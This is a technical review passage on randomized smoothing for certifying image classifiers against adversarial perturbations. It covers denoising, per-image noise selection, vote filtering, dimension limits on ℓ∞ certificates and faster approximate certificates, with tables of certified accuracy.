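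Errors in the denoiser remain a problem at high noise. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that the denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the noise estimate. They therefore search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, usually with one gradient step, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images.

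The table gives certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 73% | 58% | 38% | 56% | 28% | 20% |
| Diffusion denoising (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Worst-case denoising (2025) | 69.6% | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 40% | 29% |

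The CIFAR-10 figures for diffusion denoising come from a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained on denoised images. Extra data explains only part of the gain, since a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 76.7%, 63.8% and 36.4%. The 2025 figures come from samples of 500 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet images. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ±9 points, so the lead at radius 0.5 on ImageNet could be chance, but the gains at radii 2.0 and 3.0 are more convincing.

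On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than deterministic ℓ2 methods do. At a radius of 1, the deterministic method LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images, while smoothing with diffusion denoising certified 54.3% and the 2025 method 64%.

### Choosing the noise level

A row in the table does not describe a single classifier, because each figure uses the σ that works best at that radius. Carlini and colleagues give the results for each noise level on ImageNet:

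| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. With the 10,000 votes used here and σ = 0.25, that limit is 0.8, however robust the classifier is.

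The theorem compares the votes at x and x + δ under the same noise, so it doesn't cover using more noise for images that can tolerate it. If the noise level σ depends on the image, an attacker who changes the image can change the noise too.

Suppose a base classifier takes a single number x and returns A when x is between −1 and 1, and B otherwise. At x = 0, with σ = 0.5, A gets 95.4% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.84. If the rule for choosing the noise switches to σ = 2 at x = 0.1, A gets only 38% of the votes there, so a perturbation of 0.1 changes the answer despite being within that radius.

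Some earlier methods avoided this by storing a region around each test image and keeping σ fixed inside it, which made each answer depend on the images tested before. Another limited how fast σ could change, which left little room for adaptation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends a different approach, in which later denoising steps can adapt to what earlier noisy steps revealed. Its guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory for bounding how much a noisy output can reveal about its input.

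Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, observed that σ only has to stay constant within the certified ball. Their method trains a second network to choose σ for each image and smooths that network as well. This yields a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change. Ordinary smoothing with the chosen σ yields a radius R_c for the class. Within the smaller of the two, every perturbed image gets the same noise as the original, so the standard theorem applies:

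R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Either certificate can fail, so their error rates add, and each is allowed an error rate of 0.0005 to keep the total at 0.001. In the one-value example, the choice of σ changes at 0.1, so R_σ cannot exceed 0.1, which rules out the false radius of 0.84. Sun and colleagues formalised all their proofs in Lean, so a computer has checked the theory, but not the program that draws the samples.

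Their CIFAR-10 results use diffusion denoising, with certified accuracy given at each radius:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 4.89% |
| Chosen per image | 68.34% | 41.28% | 29.01% | 12.73% | 3.54% |
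| Chosen per image, fine-tuned | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 6.65% |

The fine-tuned version of dual smoothing beats σ = 1.0 at every radius shown and improves on the best earlier method with variable noise, which certified 39.15% at radius 0.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does better up to radius 1.25, even without fine-tuning. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 60.6% for dual smoothing and 64.4% for fixed σ = 0.5. Dual smoothing therefore lets one classifier cover a wider range of radii, but it is somewhat less accurate at the smaller ones. It also takes about 60% more time per image, 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

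### Leaving out some of the votes

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the radius can also become invalid if we discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure or which do not look like valid images.

If a filter discards 90% of the copies and one class wins 90% of the remaining votes, the probability that a copy both passes and gets that label is only 0.09. The theorem limits how fast this joint probability can change, but not that class's share of the copies that pass, because an attack can also change how many pass.

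In one of their examples, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get label 0, and those above 1, which get label 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes. Putting this share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the predicted label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

The remedy is to use the joint probabilities s_A and s_B of the top two labels:

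R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

In the example these are 0.184 and 0.136, and the radius is exactly 0.1. The corrected certificate covers the same filtered classifier and needs no extra runs of the network, but its radius shrinks when the filter is strict. With joint probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and σ = 0.5, it certifies a radius of 0.25, whereas the invalid formula would give 0.64.

The usual formula remains valid if the retained set is convex. For other filters, a proved limit on how widely the retained noise spreads can sometimes certify more than the joint probabilities do. Without such knowledge of the filter, the retained vote shares cannot guarantee any positive radius. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radii of a published confidence filter, so the problem is not limited to constructed examples. Denoising does not cause this problem, because it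 applies a fixed transformation to every copy and discards none.

### Why ℓ∞ certificates shrink with dimension

Smoothing with normal noise certifies ℓ2 balls. As with Lipschitz certificates, dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives the certified ℓ∞ radius for an image with d values. This works well at small ℓ∞ radii. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy, slightly better than the MTL-IBP network in the 2026 verification competition. But the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.75, at which their networks certified at most 25%, compared with 40.39% for SortNet at 8/255.

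The required ℓ2 radius grows with image size. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, so certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6, which is larger than the full range of a colour value.

Other kinds of noise do not avoid this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers every noise distribution that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for all base classifiers. For a given gap between the top two classes, the noise must have variance at least of order dε² in 99% of the colour values. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a related limit for methods that use only the probability of a correct vote. The ℓ∞ radius at which they can certify useful accuracy shrinks at least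 as fast as 1/√d, up to constant factors, and normal noise already achieves this rate. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that affects each value independently.

The proofs don't rule out certificates that use more information than one vote share. Double-sampling smoothing also measures the vote under a second, truncated noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) reports that the method's designers proved it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows like √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also addresses dimension, but its method is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' despite the similar name.

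Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels turns a 224 × 224 image into a 32 × 32 one and reduces the noise to a seventh. The larger image could therefore tolerate seven times as much noise, and √d is also seven times as large, so the ℓ∞ radius need not shrink. This works only if the object is still recognisable in the coarse image, and it does not raise the ℓ∞ radius above what the small image allows.

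### Faster certificates and what they give up

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify ImageNet's 50,000 test images at more than 1,500 GPU hours, and proposes a learned estimator that predicts the certified radius with fewer passes through the network.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy passes with a calculation. Their method treats all layers before the last as linear near the image:

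φ(x + η) ≈ φ(x) + Jη

where φ is the list of features that enters the last layer and J holds its derivatives. Under this approximation, normal noise in the image produces roughly normal noise in the class scores. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the distribution of scores into a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random lists of class probabilities. The program draws many such lists, counts how often each class comes first, and applies the usual confidence limit and radius formula to the counts.

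Drawing these lists takes much less computation than running the network. Certification was almost ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and up to 494 times as fast on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Lin and colleagues also report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing, without noise training, and describe the guarantee as formal.

However, the confidence limit covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, not the difference between the approximation and the network's real votes. Suppose the real vote share at σ = 0.5 is 60% but the approximation gives 90%. More draws would only narrow the estimate around 90%, and the method would report a radius of 0.64, although the real vote share supports only 0.13.

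The approximation is also least reliable at the noise levels used in smoothing, because its derivation assumes small noise and smoothing noise extends far outside the balls in which adversarial training makes a network nearly linear. The reported gains in radius do not resolve this problem. The standard formula is already tight, so for the same network and noise, a much larger radius generally has to come from a higher estimated vote share. Without a proved bound on the approximation error, the result is an estimate of the certified radius, much like CLEVER's score.

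Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, openly give up a different part of the guarantee. Their proxy certificate is a test that needs little compute, such as checking whether the network's highest class probability on one noisy copy of an image exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the test accepts an image whose prediction an attacker has changed. They set λ so that the probability of a false approval is at most a chosen level, such as 5%, for any attack within the radius.

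To set λ, the method needs a set of unlabelled images from the same source as the clean images it will later receive. It also uses the smoothing theorem, applied to the average rate of false approvals instead of a single image's vote. An attack of length r can raise a rate q to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ)

With r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, an attack can raise a rate of 2.7% under noise alone to 5%. The simplest version of the method therefore sets λ to keep the rate on noisy calibration images below about 2.7%.

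Zargarbashi and colleagues compared this with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14. The share certified includes images that the network classifies wrongly but consistently:

| Certificate | Share certified | Network passes to certify | Passes including the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

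The prediction still needs a vote of 50 copies, so the proxy alone reduces the total by a factor of 39. Using smoothing as a fallback recovers the full share of certified images but is only 2.4 times as fast as ordinary smoothing, and its guarantee is still an average.

At the 5% level, the proxy's guarantee allows an average of up to 50 false approvals per 1,000 inputs, and all of them could belong to one rare class. The rate for a particular calibration set may also exceed 5%, because the guarantee averages over calibration sets too. Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% for each image, including images unlike any in the training data. The proxy may suit a service that handles many ordinary images and can tolerate occasional errors, but it cannot show that the prediction for a particular image is safe.
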